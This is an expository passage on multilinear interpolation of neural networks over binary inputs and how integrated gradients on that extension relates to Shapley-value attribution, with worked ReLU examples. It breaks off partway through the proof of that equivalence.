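# Multilinear interpolation of a neural network over binary inputs, and its use in attribution

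## Binary inputs and the problem they pose for gradient-based attribution

Multilinear interpolation extends a function from the corners of a cube to the whole cube, using the only polynomial that is linear in each coordinate separately and equals the function at every corner. This is useful for a neural network whose inputs can only be 0 or 1. Its output is meaningful only at the corners, but some popular methods for explaining that output depend on how it changes between them.

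Attribution methods divide a model's output among its input features. Two of the best-known are the Shapley value and integrated gradients. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, compares outputs only at the corners of the cube, while integrated gradients follows a straight line through the interior. Integrated gradients computed on the model's multilinear interpolating polynomial gives the Shapley value.

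### Where binary inputs come from

Some data are binary to begin with. A table of houses may have a column that is 1 if the building has a lift and 0 if it doesn't, and a value in between would describe no real house. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) trains a network to predict house prices in Bangalore from 38 columns, all binary except area and number of bedrooms. It also uses data on electron collisions from the physics laboratory CERN, in which each of two particles has a charge of +1 or −1. Adding 1 to the charge and halving the result gives 0 or 1, and any other input with two possible values can be recoded as 0 or 1 too.

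A researcher can also create binary inputs for a model that has none by using a mask, which is a list containing a 0 or 1 for each feature. A feature keeps its value where the mask has a 1 and takes a replacement value where it has a 0. If the original input and the replacement values are fixed, the model's output depends only on the mask, even if the features are words or pixels. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods*, a 2020 survey, describes many explanation methods in these terms and concludes that removal can explain virtually any function.

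For language models, the replacement is usually a special token (a token is a word or piece of a word). *TextGenSHAP* (2023) puts a padding token wherever the mask has a 0. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) uses a masking token, keeps the model's own special tokens fixed, and takes the model's prediction for one class as the output. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) masks the nodes of a graph, such as the atoms of a molecule, and gives each masked node the average feature values. The binary variables can also switch units inside the network on and off, as in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), where the output can be anything from a performance score to a batch of 32 generated faces.

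Heidari and Rabusseau point out that the choice of replacement values, and the choice to overwrite a node rather than delete it, are modelling decisions that define the function under study. Two researchers who mask the same network differently are therefore studying different functions and shouldn't expect their attributions to match. The function is also specific to one input, so a second molecule needs its own set of masked runs.

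With $n$ binary inputs there are $2^n$ combinations, which are the vertices of the cube $[0,1]^n$. The model's truth table lists its output at every vertex. Some papers label the vertices with −1 and 1 instead. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (2022) does so because it makes Fourier analysis simpler, but the cube is the same. The 36 binary columns in the Bangalore data give about 69 billion vertices, but the data has only 1,591 complete records of actual houses.

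### What an attribution has to divide

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one per feature, giving each feature's contribution to the prediction at an input $x$ relative to a baseline input $x'$. The definition includes a baseline because blaming a cause usually means imagining its absence. For an image network, the baseline might be a black image. When the input describes a house, the baseline can be another real house, as in Hama and colleagues' work.

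The choice of baseline also determines which features can receive attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example of a refused loan. An applicant can get a high school diploma but can't get younger, so it makes sense to choose a baseline with the applicant's own age. Age then receives no attribution, and the whole difference in output is attributed to features the applicant could change.

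A mask $z$ turns every such comparison into the same problem on the cube, with $z_i = 1$ when feature $i$ has its explained value and $z_i = 0$ when it has its baseline value. The explained input becomes $(1,\dots,1)$, the baseline becomes $(0,\dots,0)$, and the other vertices mix features from the two inputs. This works for binary data too, and features that have the same value in both inputs are left out. Hama and colleagues picked pairs of houses that differ in at least 12 features, so each pair gives a cube with at least $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ vertices.

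An attribution satisfies completeness if its values add up to the difference in output, $F(x) - F(x')$. This is easy to achieve in a linear model. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* explains that if you multiply each coefficient by its feature value, treating categorical features as zeros and ones, the products add up to the prediction minus the intercept.

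In a deep network, the natural substitute for coefficients is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives, each giving the rate at which the output changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed. This substitute can fail badly. In one example from the same post, an image network gave the label "fireboat" a score of 0.999961, but the gradient multiplied by the input summed to only 0.000046. The score had levelled off well before the image reached full brightness, so the gradient at the image itself was almost zero. Binary inputs add a further difficulty, because the gradient at a vertex describes the effect of a tiny change away from 0 or 1, which is impossible for a binary input, and we want to know the effect of switching the input from one value to the other.

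### Two networks with one truth table

A small example will serve from here on. Take two networks with three binary inputs and one unit each, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ is $s$ if $s$ is positive and 0 otherwise:

$$A(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2), \qquad B(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 3).$$

Their weights differ, and so do the sums inside the ReLU at several vertices, but the outputs are the same at all eight.

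| $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ | Sum inside A | Sum inside B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| (0,0,1) | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1,1) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (1,1,1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The second and third inputs each add 1 to the output, but only when the first input is 1. If the explained input is (1,1,1) and the baseline is (0,0,0), an attribution that satisfies completeness must divide an output difference of 2 among the three inputs.

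Switching off each input alone and recording the drop in output can give attributions that don't add up to the total to be shared. Starting from (1,1,1), switching off $x_1$ lowers the output by 2, and switching off $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone lowers it by 1. These drops add up to 4, which is twice the total. Switching on each input alone from (0,0,0) gives three zeros. The drops add up to too much because the inputs interact, so the unit of output that $x_1$ and $x_2$ produce together is counted once for each of them. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, make this objection to a common estimator in genetics, which changes one genetic variant at a time. Its attributions are guaranteed to add up to the total when the model is additive, meaning that each variant's effect is the same whatever the others are, but generally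 not when variants interact.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value divides credit among the features by averaging over the orders in which they can be switched, one at a time, from their baseline values to their explained values. A feature's marginal effect in a given order is the change in output when that feature is switched. Within any one order, these effects add up to the full difference in output, because each step starts where the previous one ended. The Shapley value of a feature is its marginal effect averaged over all $n!$ orders.

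With three inputs there are six orders:

| Order of switching | Change at $x_1$ | Change at $x_2$ | Change at $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2, x_3, x_1$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3, x_2, x_1$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

So the Shapley values are $(1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which add up to 2. They are the same for A and B because the calculation uses only the truth table.

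Many orders repeat the same comparison. The marginal effect of feature $i$ depends on which features came before it but not on how they were arranged. Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ features, $S$ for the set that came before $i$, and $v(S)$ for the model's output when the features in $S$ have their explained values and the rest have their baseline values. Grouping the orders by $S$ gives the usual formula:

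$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it. For $x_1$ in the example, the sets $\{x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$ each have weight 1/6 and marginal effect 1, while $\{x_2,x_3\}$ has weight 1/3 and marginal effect 2. The empty set contributes nothing, so the total is again 1.

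The standard argument for this average is a uniqueness theorem, which shows that it is the only rule that satisfies completeness (game theorists call it efficiency), gives zero to features that never change the output, gives interchangeable features equal attributions, and gives a sum of functions the sum of their attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi caution that the theorem applies only after $v$ is chosen. Different choices of $v$ lead to very different attributions, all called Shapley values. They use the name Baseline Shapley for the choice made above, which fills in absent features from a baseline.

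### Integrated gradients and the fractions on its path

The number of terms in the Shapley formula doubles with every added feature, which makes exact calculation hopeless for large models. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a much cheaper method. Instead of switching features one by one, it moves all of them together along the straight line from the baseline to the explained input and adds up the gradient on the way:

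$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the explained input. The factor in front is the change in coordinate $i$, which is 1 if the coordinate goes from 0 to 1, −1 if it goes from 1 to 0, and 0 if it stays the same. (Hama and colleagues print the integral without this factor, but completeness requires it.) By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. Integrating this rate over $\alpha$ gives $F(x) - F(x')$, so the attributions sum to that difference. In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of $F(x) - F(x')$.

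Sundararajan and Najmi observe that integrated gradients follows the diagonal of the cube, while the Shapley value averages over paths along its edges. The two methods can divide the same total differently. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with baseline (0,0) and explained input (1,3), integrated gradients gives the whole difference of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the line between the two points. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

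For images, the diagonal is arguably a more natural route than the edges of the cube. The points between a black image and a photograph are dimmer versions of the photograph, whereas the edges lead through patchworks of black and real pixels. The reverse is true for binary inputs. Every point strictly between the ends of the diagonal has a fractional value for each input that changes, so a house could have a value of 0.75 for the input that records whether it has a lift. Points along an edge also have a fractional value, but the Shapley value uses only the outputs at the edge's ends. The combinations of inputs there may be rare or odd (Sundararajan and colleagues worry about combinations far from anything in the training data), but each is an input that one could actually give to the model.

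Some models have no output for fractional inputs. Niwarthana and colleagues study such models, which predict Parkinson's disease from brain scans and genotypes, where a genotype is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2). The network looks up a learned vector for each of the three values. It has no vector for 0.5 copies, and therefore no gradient there, so the integral doesn't exist in the original inputs. The integral does exist along a path between the learned vectors, but the result depends on the path, and training directly constrains the model only at the genotypes in the data. In the model they tested, the gradients away from those points were large and variable.

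*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the same problem in bank forecasting. Between two runs of a forecast, staff may have replaced the model's code or made a governance decision, and a forecast cannot be run with half of a code replacement. The paper recommends keeping such changes as on-off players in a Shapley calculation.

An ordinary network like A or B also produces outputs for fractional inputs, which makes the problem easier to miss. At (0.75, 0.75, 0.75), three quarters of the way along the line from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1), A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.75. No test on binary inputs could reveal this difference, since the truth tables are identical, but a method that integrates gradients along the line is sensitive to it.

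Hama and colleagues describe three ways to apply integrated gradients to binary inputs. Casting treats the zeros and ones as ordinary numbers and feeds the fractional values along the path to the original network. Interpolating replaces the network with its multilinear extension, the polynomial described at the start, and integrates the gradients of that. Jumping switches each binary input from its baseline value to its explained value at a single point on the path and attributes the resulting change in output to that input. They choose casting because it requires far less computation than the other two. Interpolating has the advantage that A and B, which have the same truth table, also have the same extension.

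## Building the multilinear extension from the model's values at the vertices

A model with one binary input has two vertices, and the simplest way to fill the gap between them is a straight line. If the model outputs $f(0)$ at one end and $f(1)$ at the other, the line is

$$g(x) = (1-x)\,f(0) + x\,f(1).$$

The network's own output may differ from the interpolating line between the vertices. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$ is 0 at both vertices but rises to 1/2 halfway between them. The line depends only on the values at the two vertices, so it is 0 everywhere between them.

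With two inputs, we interpolate twice. First we interpolate along $x_1$ on the edge of the square where $x_2 = 0$, and again on the edge where $x_2 = 1$. Then we interpolate between the two results along $x_2$. Multiplying out gives one term per corner:

$$g(x_1,x_2) = (1-x_1)(1-x_2)f(0,0) + x_1(1-x_2)f(1,0) + (1-x_1)x_2f(0,1) + x_1x_2f(1,1).$$

Starting with $x_2$ gives the same four terms. If we hold $x_3$ at 0 in the running example, the outputs at the corners are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the formula reduces to $x_1x_2$. This surface is straight along any line parallel to an axis, which is all that "multilinear" means. It curves along the diagonal, where both inputs equal $t$ and the height is $t^2$.

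Each further input doubles the number of terms. For $n$ inputs, let $N$ be the set of all inputs and let $1_S$ be the vertex with ones for the inputs in $S$ and zeros elsewhere. The multilinear extension is

$$g(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} f(1_S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i \prod_{i \notin S} (1 - x_i).$$

The value $f(1_S)$ equals $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula. Each product contains every coordinate once, as either $x_i$ or $1-x_i$, so $g$ is linear in each coordinate. *Pivotal decompositions of functions* (2012) derives the formula for $g$ by repeatedly applying one identity, known in switching circuit theory as the Shannon decomposition. The identity is that $f(x)$ equals $x_k$ times the output with input $k$ set to 1, plus $(1-x_k)$ times the output with input $k$ set to 0. At a vertex, one term is zero and the other equals $f(x)$. Applying the identity to each input in turn gives the sum over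 all $2^n$ vertices.

### The weights

The product multiplying $f(1_S)$ is the weight of the vertex $1_S$. Here are the eight weights for the running example, with their values at (0.75, 0.75, 0.75), the point where networks A and B gave different outputs.

| Vertex | Weight | Weight at (0.75, 0.75, 0.75) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | $(1-x_1)(1-x_2)(1-x_3)$ | 1/64 | 0 |
| (1,0,0) | $x_1(1-x_2)(1-x_3)$ | 3/64 | 0 |
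| (0,1,0) | $(1-x_1)x_2(1-x_3)$ | 3/64 | 0 |
| (0,0,1) | $(1-x_1)(1-x_2)x_3$ | 3/64 | 0 |
| (1,1,0) | $x_1x_2(1-x_3)$ | 9/64 | 1 |
| (1,0,1) | $x_1(1-x_2)x_3$ | 9/64 | 1 |
| (0,1,1) | $(1-x_1)x_2x_3$ | 9/64 | 0 |
| (1,1,1) | $x_1x_2x_3$ | 27/64 | 2 |

Only three vertices have an output other than 0, so

$$g(x) = x_1x_2(1-x_3) + x_1(1-x_2)x_3 + 2x_1x_2x_3 = x_1x_2 + x_1x_3.$$

The triple products cancel. At (0.75, 0.75, 0.75), the extension is 1.125, while A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.75, even though all three functions agree at every vertex.

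That agreement holds for any $f$, because each weight is 1 at its own vertex and 0 at all the others. At $1_S$, every factor in the weight of $S$ equals 1. At any other vertex $1_T$, at least one input differs from its value in $1_S$, and the factor for that input is 0.

Inside the cube, every factor lies between 0 and 1, so no weight is negative. The weights also sum to 1, because they are the terms we get by expanding the product of $(x_i + (1-x_i))$ over all inputs, which equals 1. Each term takes either $x_i$ or $1-x_i$ from every bracket, so each of the $2^n$ weights appears exactly once.

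The extension is therefore a weighted average of the vertex outputs and can't go below the smallest or above the largest. If the model outputs a probability, $g$ is a probability everywhere in the cube. *On the compounding of higher order monotonic pseudo-Boolean functions* (2021) notes a special case, that the extension is non-negative on the cube exactly when $f$ is non-negative at the vertices. Between vertices, the network itself can go outside the range of its vertex outputs, as the bump in the one-input example shows. Outside the cube, the weights still sum to 1, but some turn negative and the bound fails. At (2,1,1), $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3$ is 4, twice the largest output in the truth table.

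### Why there is only one

Suppose $g$ and $h$ are both linear in each coordinate and both equal $f$ at every vertex. Their difference $d = g - h$ is also linear in each coordinate, and it is 0 at every vertex. Only one coordinate varies along an edge of the cube, so $d$ is linear there. Since $d$ is 0 at both ends, it is 0 along the whole edge.

A point with two fractional coordinates lies on a segment, parallel to an axis, whose ends each have only one. We have just seen that $d$ is 0 at both ends, and $d$ is linear along the segment, so $d$ is 0 at the point too. The same argument works for three fractional coordinates, then four, and so on up to $n$, so $d$ is 0 on the whole cube and $g$ and $h$ are the same function.

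The proof depends on linearity in each coordinate. Without that condition, many functions on the cube match the model at every vertex. For example, $x_1^2x_2 + x_1x_3$ matches the running example at all eight vertices, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, but it is quadratic in $x_1$. Networks A and B also match. Since all these functions have the same truth table, the reason for using the multilinear extension has to come from its other properties.

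### The extension as an average output

The weights are also probabilities. Suppose we set each input $i$ to 1 with probability $x_i$ and to 0 otherwise, independently of the other inputs. The probability of getting vertex $1_S$ is then the product of $x_i$ for the inputs in $S$ and $1-x_i$ for the rest, which is the weight of $1_S$. Heidari and Rabusseau describe the extension for their masked graphs as the expected output when each node enters independently with its own probability. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, likewise interpret $x_j$ as the probability that feature $j$ takes part.

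This lets us interpret the fractions on the path of integrated gradients as probabilities. A value of 0.75 for the lift means that the house has a lift with probability 0.75, and the model is evaluated only on zeros and ones. In the running example, the point (0.75, 0.75, 0.75) corresponds to 64 equally likely draws. Of these, 27 land on (1,1,1) and give an output of 2, 18 give an output of 1, and the remaining 19 give 0, so the average output is 1.125. At the centre of the cube every vertex is equally likely, so $g$ is the plain average of the truth table, which is 0.5 in the example.

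Feeding the fractions to the original network gives the output at the average input instead of the average of the outputs. The two are equal when the model is linear. A ReLU of a linear sum is convex, so its output at the average input can't exceed its average output, and both A and B fall short of 1.125.

The construction draws each input independently, even if the inputs are correlated in the data. If most buildings with a lift also have a security guard, independent draws will still produce many buildings with one and not the other. So $g$ gives weight to combinations that may not appear in the training data, and its values in the interior are only as reliable as the model's outputs on those combinations.

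### Derivatives as average differences

To find the derivative with respect to $x_i$, pair each set $S$ that leaves out $i$ with the set $S \cup \{i\}$. Their two weights differ only in the factor for input $i$, which is $1-x_i$ in the first and $x_i$ in the second. Differentiating turns these factors into −1 and 1, leaving

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[f(1_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(1_S)\bigr] \prod_{j \in S} x_j \prod_{j \notin S,\; j \neq i} (1-x_j).$$

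The bracket is the effect of switching input $i$ from 0 to 1 when, among the other inputs, exactly those in $S$ are on. The products give the probability that exactly those inputs are on when the other inputs are drawn independently. The derivative is therefore the average effect of switching input $i$ from 0 to 1, and *On the compounding of higher order monotonic pseudo-Boolean functions* describes it as the multilinear extension of the bracketed differences.

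In the example, $\partial g/\partial x_1 = x_2 + x_3$, and the derivatives with respect to $x_2$ and $x_3$ both equal $x_1$. These derivatives match the pattern in the truth table.

Because $g$ is linear in $x_i$, its derivative with respect to $x_i$ doesn't depend on $x_i$, so it equals the change in output when $x_i$ switches from 0 to 1 with the other inputs fixed. At (1,1,1), B's derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 3, although switching $x_1$ off lowers the output by only 2. The extension's derivative there is $x_2 + x_3 = 2$, which matches the drop. The full gradient of $g$ at (1,1,1) is (2, 1, 1). These are the same three drops that added up to too much earlier, so even on the extension, the gradient at a single vertex doesn't give a complete attribution.

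An effect that has the same sign at every vertex keeps that sign in the interior. For example, if switching on an input never lowers the output at any vertex, every bracket in the formula is at least 0, so $g$ never falls as that input rises. *Pivotal decompositions of functions* states that a multilinear polynomial is non-decreasing in every input on the cube if and only if it is non-decreasing on the vertices. The rule fails for the network with the bump, whose output falls over the second half of the interval even though switching the input fully on leaves the output unchanged.

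Differentiating again with respect to a second input $j$ gives the average of

$$f(1_{S \cup \{i,j\}}) - f(1_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(1_{S \cup \{j\}}) + f(1_S),$$

which is the effect of switching on $j$ when $i$ is on, minus its effect when $i$ is off. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, call this difference the marginal interaction between $i$ and $j$. For $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example it is 1 everywhere in the cube.

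### Monomials and interaction coefficients

Multiplying out all the factors $1-x_i$ turns the vertex formula into a sum of monomials, each a product of distinct inputs with a coefficient in front:

$$g(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} a(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

The numbers $a(S)$ are the interaction coefficients. We can find them without doing the algebra, by evaluating $g$ at the vertices. At $1_S$, a monomial equals 1 if all of its inputs belong to $S$ and 0 otherwise, so $f(1_S)$ is the sum of $a(T)$ over all subsets $T$ of $S$. We start with the empty set, where $a(\varnothing)$ is the output at the baseline. For a single input, $a(\{i\})$ is the change from switching on $i$ alone. A pair's coefficient is whatever remains of its output after subtracting the baseline output and the two single changes:

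$$a(\{i,j\}) = f(1_{\{i,j\}}) - f(1_{\{i\}}) - f(1_{\{j\}}) + f(1_\varnothing).$$

Continuing to larger sets gives the inclusion-exclusion formula

$$a(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(1_T).$$

The signs alternate because each subtraction removes some smaller effects more than once, and the next step adds them back. In the running example, every single-input coefficient is 0 because switching on one input alone does nothing. The pairs give $a(\{1,2\}) = 1$, $a(\{1,3\}) = 1$ and $a(\{2,3\}) = 0$. For all three inputs together, the formula starts with the output 2 at (1,1,1) and subtracts the three outputs with two inputs on (1, 1 and 0). The remaining terms are 0, so the coefficient is $2 - 1 - 1 - 0 = 0$. The result is again $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3$.

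Grabisch and colleagues explain that game theorists call these coefficients dividends, and that in combinatorics they form the Möbius transform of the function. The $2^n$ coefficients determine the $2^n$ values in the truth table, and vice versa.

Couceiro, Lehtonen and Waldhauser (2010), in *The arity gap of order-preserving functions and extensions of pseudo-Boolean functions*, state that $f$ depends on an input if and only if the input appears in the polynomial. So if switching an input doesn't change the output at any vertex, that input is absent from the extension, however much the network's output varies with it at fractional values.

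Interaction coefficients describe the model as seen from the baseline, and choosing another reference point changes them. Grabisch and colleagues show this using the Taylor expansion, which rebuilds a function from its derivatives at one point. For a multilinear polynomial the expansion is short, because differentiating twice with respect to the same input gives 0. Expanding around any point $y$ gives

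$$g(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} D_S g(y) \prod_{i \in S} (x_i - y_i),$$

where $D_S g(y)$ is the derivative taken once with respect to each input in $S$. Setting $y = (0,\dots,0)$ gives the monomial form. With $y = (1,1,1)$, the running example becomes

$$2 - 2(1-x_1) - (1-x_2) - (1-x_3) + (1-x_1)(1-x_2) + (1-x_1)(1-x_3).$$

This is the same function as $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3$. The single-input terms, which were all 0 from the baseline, now contain the drops of 2, 1 and 1, and the two pair terms correct for the double counting. So a statement such as "input 2 has no effect of its own" is true of the running example only relative to (0,0,0).

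### The Fourier form

Expanding around the centre of the cube treats the two values of each input evenly. If we relabel the inputs as $s_i = 2x_i - 1$, which is −1 when the input is off and 1 when it is on, then $x_i - \tfrac12 = s_i/2$ and the expansion becomes

$$g = \sum_{S \subseteq N} \hat f(S) \prod_{i \in S} s_i, \qquad \hat f(S) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{T \subseteq N} f(1_T) \prod_{i \in S} s_i(1_T),$$

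where $s_i(1_T)$ is the label of input $i$ at vertex $1_T$. This is the Fourier form. Each coefficient is an average over the whole truth table with some of the signs reversed, and it equals $D_S g$ at the centre divided by $2^{|S|}$. For the running example, substituting $x_i = (1+s_i)/2$ gives

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 s_1 + \tfrac14 s_2 + \tfrac14 s_3 + \tfrac14 s_1s_2 + \tfrac14 s_1s_3.$$

The constant 1/2 is the average output. The coefficient of $s_1$ is half the average effect of switching on $x_1$, because going from −1 to 1 is a change of 2. Some texts label "off" as 1 and "on" as −1, which flips the sign of the coefficient of every term with an odd number of inputs.

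In *Bases and transforms of set functions*, Grabisch treats the monomials and the products of signs as two bases of the same vector space. Which one is more compact depends on the function. A model that outputs 1 only when all $n$ inputs are on has a single monomial but $2^n$ Fourier terms, each with a coefficient of size $1/2^n$. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are on and 0 otherwise, has only two Fourier terms, a constant and the product of all the signs. But with ten inputs it has 1,023 monomials, and the monomial containing all ten inputs has a coefficient of −512 even though the output never exceeds 1.

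The Fourier form is also better suited to approximation. The product of any two different Fourier terms averages to 0 over the full set of vertices, so cutting the sum off at a given degree gives the closest polynomial of that degree in squared error. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) studies these approximations degree by degree. In the running example, keeping only the constant and single-input terms gives a mean squared error of 1/8 in the Fourier form and 3/4 in the monomial form, where those terms are all 0.

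### Origins in game theory and Boolean methods

Owen (1972) introduced the extension in *Multilinear Extensions of Games* for games in which players form coalitions. Such a game assigns a value to each coalition, and each coalition corresponds to the vertex with a 1 for every player in it. Owen defined the extension as a function on the cube that is linear in each variable and equals the game at the vertices. He presented it as a way to help compute the values of large games, and he used it to write the Shapley value as an integral.

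The polynomial predates Owen's work. In the 1960s, Peter Hammer and Sergiu Rudeanu showed that every pseudo-Boolean function, meaning a function from zeros and ones to real numbers, has a unique expression as a multilinear polynomial. Their result covers only the vertices. There, $x_i^2 = x_i$, so dropping the exponents reduces any polynomial to a multilinear one. Owen let the inputs of the same polynomial vary between 0 and 1. Grabisch and colleagues credit him with proving, in a 1988 book chapter, that no other multilinear function on the cube agrees with the game at the vertices.

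The empty coalition in a game usually has a value of 0. A neural network's output at the baseline is rarely 0, but the construction does not require it to be. The baseline output enters the monomial form only as the constant $a(\varnothing)$, which disappears from every derivative.

### The Lovász extension

Couceiro and colleagues call the multilinear extension perhaps the most natural way to extend a pseudo-Boolean function, but they also study another, the Lovász extension. It uses the same interaction coefficients and replaces each product with a minimum:

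$$L(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} a(S) \min_{i \in S} x_i,$$

where the term for the empty set is just the constant $a(\varnothing)$. At the vertices a product of zeros and ones equals their minimum, so $L$ matches the truth table too. Elsewhere the two extensions generally differ. The running example becomes $\min(x_1,x_2) + \min(x_1,x_3)$, which is 1.5 at (0.75, 0.75, 0.75), compared with 1.125 for the multilinear extension.

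*Axiomatizations of quasi-Lovász extensions of pseudo-Boolean functions* (2010) defines the Lovász extension by cutting the cube into $n!$ simplices, one for each way of ordering the coordinates by size. On each simplex, the extension is the only affine function that matches the outputs at the $n+1$ corners. At (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), the order from largest to smallest is $x_1, x_2, x_3$, so the corners are (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). Switching on the inputs in that order changes the output by 0, then 1, then 1. Multiplying each change by its coordinate and adding the results gives $0.9 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.7$. This uses four model outputs, while the multilinear extension uses all eight.

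The Lovász extension is also an average output over random binary inputs. We draw a single threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 and switch on every input whose value is at least that threshold, rather than tossing a separate coin for each input. All the inputs in $S$ are then on with probability $\min_{i \in S} x_i$, so the average output is $L(x)$. Each input is still on with probability $x_i$, but the inputs are now as positively correlated as these probabilities allow.

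*A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) points out that this function coincides with the Choquet integral, which specialists in decision-making use to combine scores on several criteria when the importance of a criterion depends on which others are present.

The Lovász extension can lack a gradient along the entire diagonal path used by integrated gradients. Its flat pieces meet where two coordinates are equal, and the surface can have a kink there. All the coordinates are equal on the diagonal, so the whole path can run along kinks, as it does in the running example. Moving the path slightly to one side gives the marginal effects for a single order of switching, such as (0, 1, 1) for the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$, and choosing a different side gives a different order. Averaging the gradient over the whole cube instead of the path solves this problem. Each order has a simplex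 of the same volume, so all orders get equal weight, and the average is the Shapley value, by a result of Grabisch and colleagues. The multilinear extension has no kinks, so its gradient exists at every point of the diagonal.

### Models with some continuous inputs

Many models mix binary inputs with continuous ones, such as the area of a house. Hama and colleagues interpolate only over the binary inputs and leave the rest as they are. If the first $m$ inputs are binary, $M$ is the set of those inputs, and $c$ stands for the continuous ones, the extension is

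$$g(x,c) = \sum_{S \subseteq M} f(1_S, c) \prod_{i \in S} x_i \prod_{i \in M \setminus S} (1-x_i).$$

For each fixed $c$, $g$ is an ordinary multilinear extension, and it equals the network whenever the first $m$ inputs are all 0 or 1. The vertex outputs change with $c$, so $g$ keeps the network's nonlinearity in the continuous inputs. Its derivative with respect to a continuous input is the weighted average of the network's derivatives at the $2^m$ binary combinations.

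For a house, $g$ is the average predicted price at a given area and number of bedrooms when the other features are drawn independently. Along the path of integrated gradients, the area grows steadily while the probabilities of having a lift or a guard rise or fall, so the network must be rerun on every binary combination at each new area. A mask avoids this by making the area binary too, so the network runs only on the baseline area and the explained area, and one truth table is enough for the whole path. These two interpolations of the same model can give different attributions.

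With continuous inputs, two networks that agree at every vertex can still have different extensions. If the third input of A and B can take any value $c$ from 0 to 2 while the first two stay binary, the extension of B is $x_1c + x_1x_2$. The extension of A adds the term $(1-x_1)\,x_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-1)$, which is 0 up to $c = 1$ and can be positive above it. The extensions differ even at inputs the models could actually receive. At (0,1,2), for example, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

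## Why integrated gradients on the extension gives the Shapley value

Suppose the baseline is $(0,\dots,0)$, the explained input is $(1,\dots,1)$, and we apply integrated gradients to the multilinear extension $g$. Every coordinate changes by 1, so the factor in front of the integral is 1. The straight path consists of the points $(t,t,\dots,t)$ for $t$ from 0 to 1, and the attribution of input $i$ is

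$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}(t,t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

This integral equals the Shapley value $\phi_i$. The most direct proof compares the two formulas term by term, and two other proofs make it easier to understand why the formulas agree.

### Matching the weights

The derivative of $g$ is the average effect of switching on input $i$ when the other inputs are on independently, each with its own probability. On the diagonal, all these probabilities equal $t$. The probability that exactly the inputs in $S$ are on then depends only on the size of $S$, and the derivative takes the form that Liu and colleagues give:

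$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}(t,\dots,t) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]\,t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-1-|S|}.$$

The sum runs over all sets $S$ that leave out $i$, and the brackets are the marginal effects from the Shapley formula. They don't depend on $t$, so we only have to integrate the weights. For whole numbers $a \ge 1$ and $b \ge 0$, integration by parts gives

$$\int_0^1 t^a(1-t)^b\,dt = \frac{a}{b+1}\int_0^1 t^{a-1}(1-t)^{b+1}\,dt.$$

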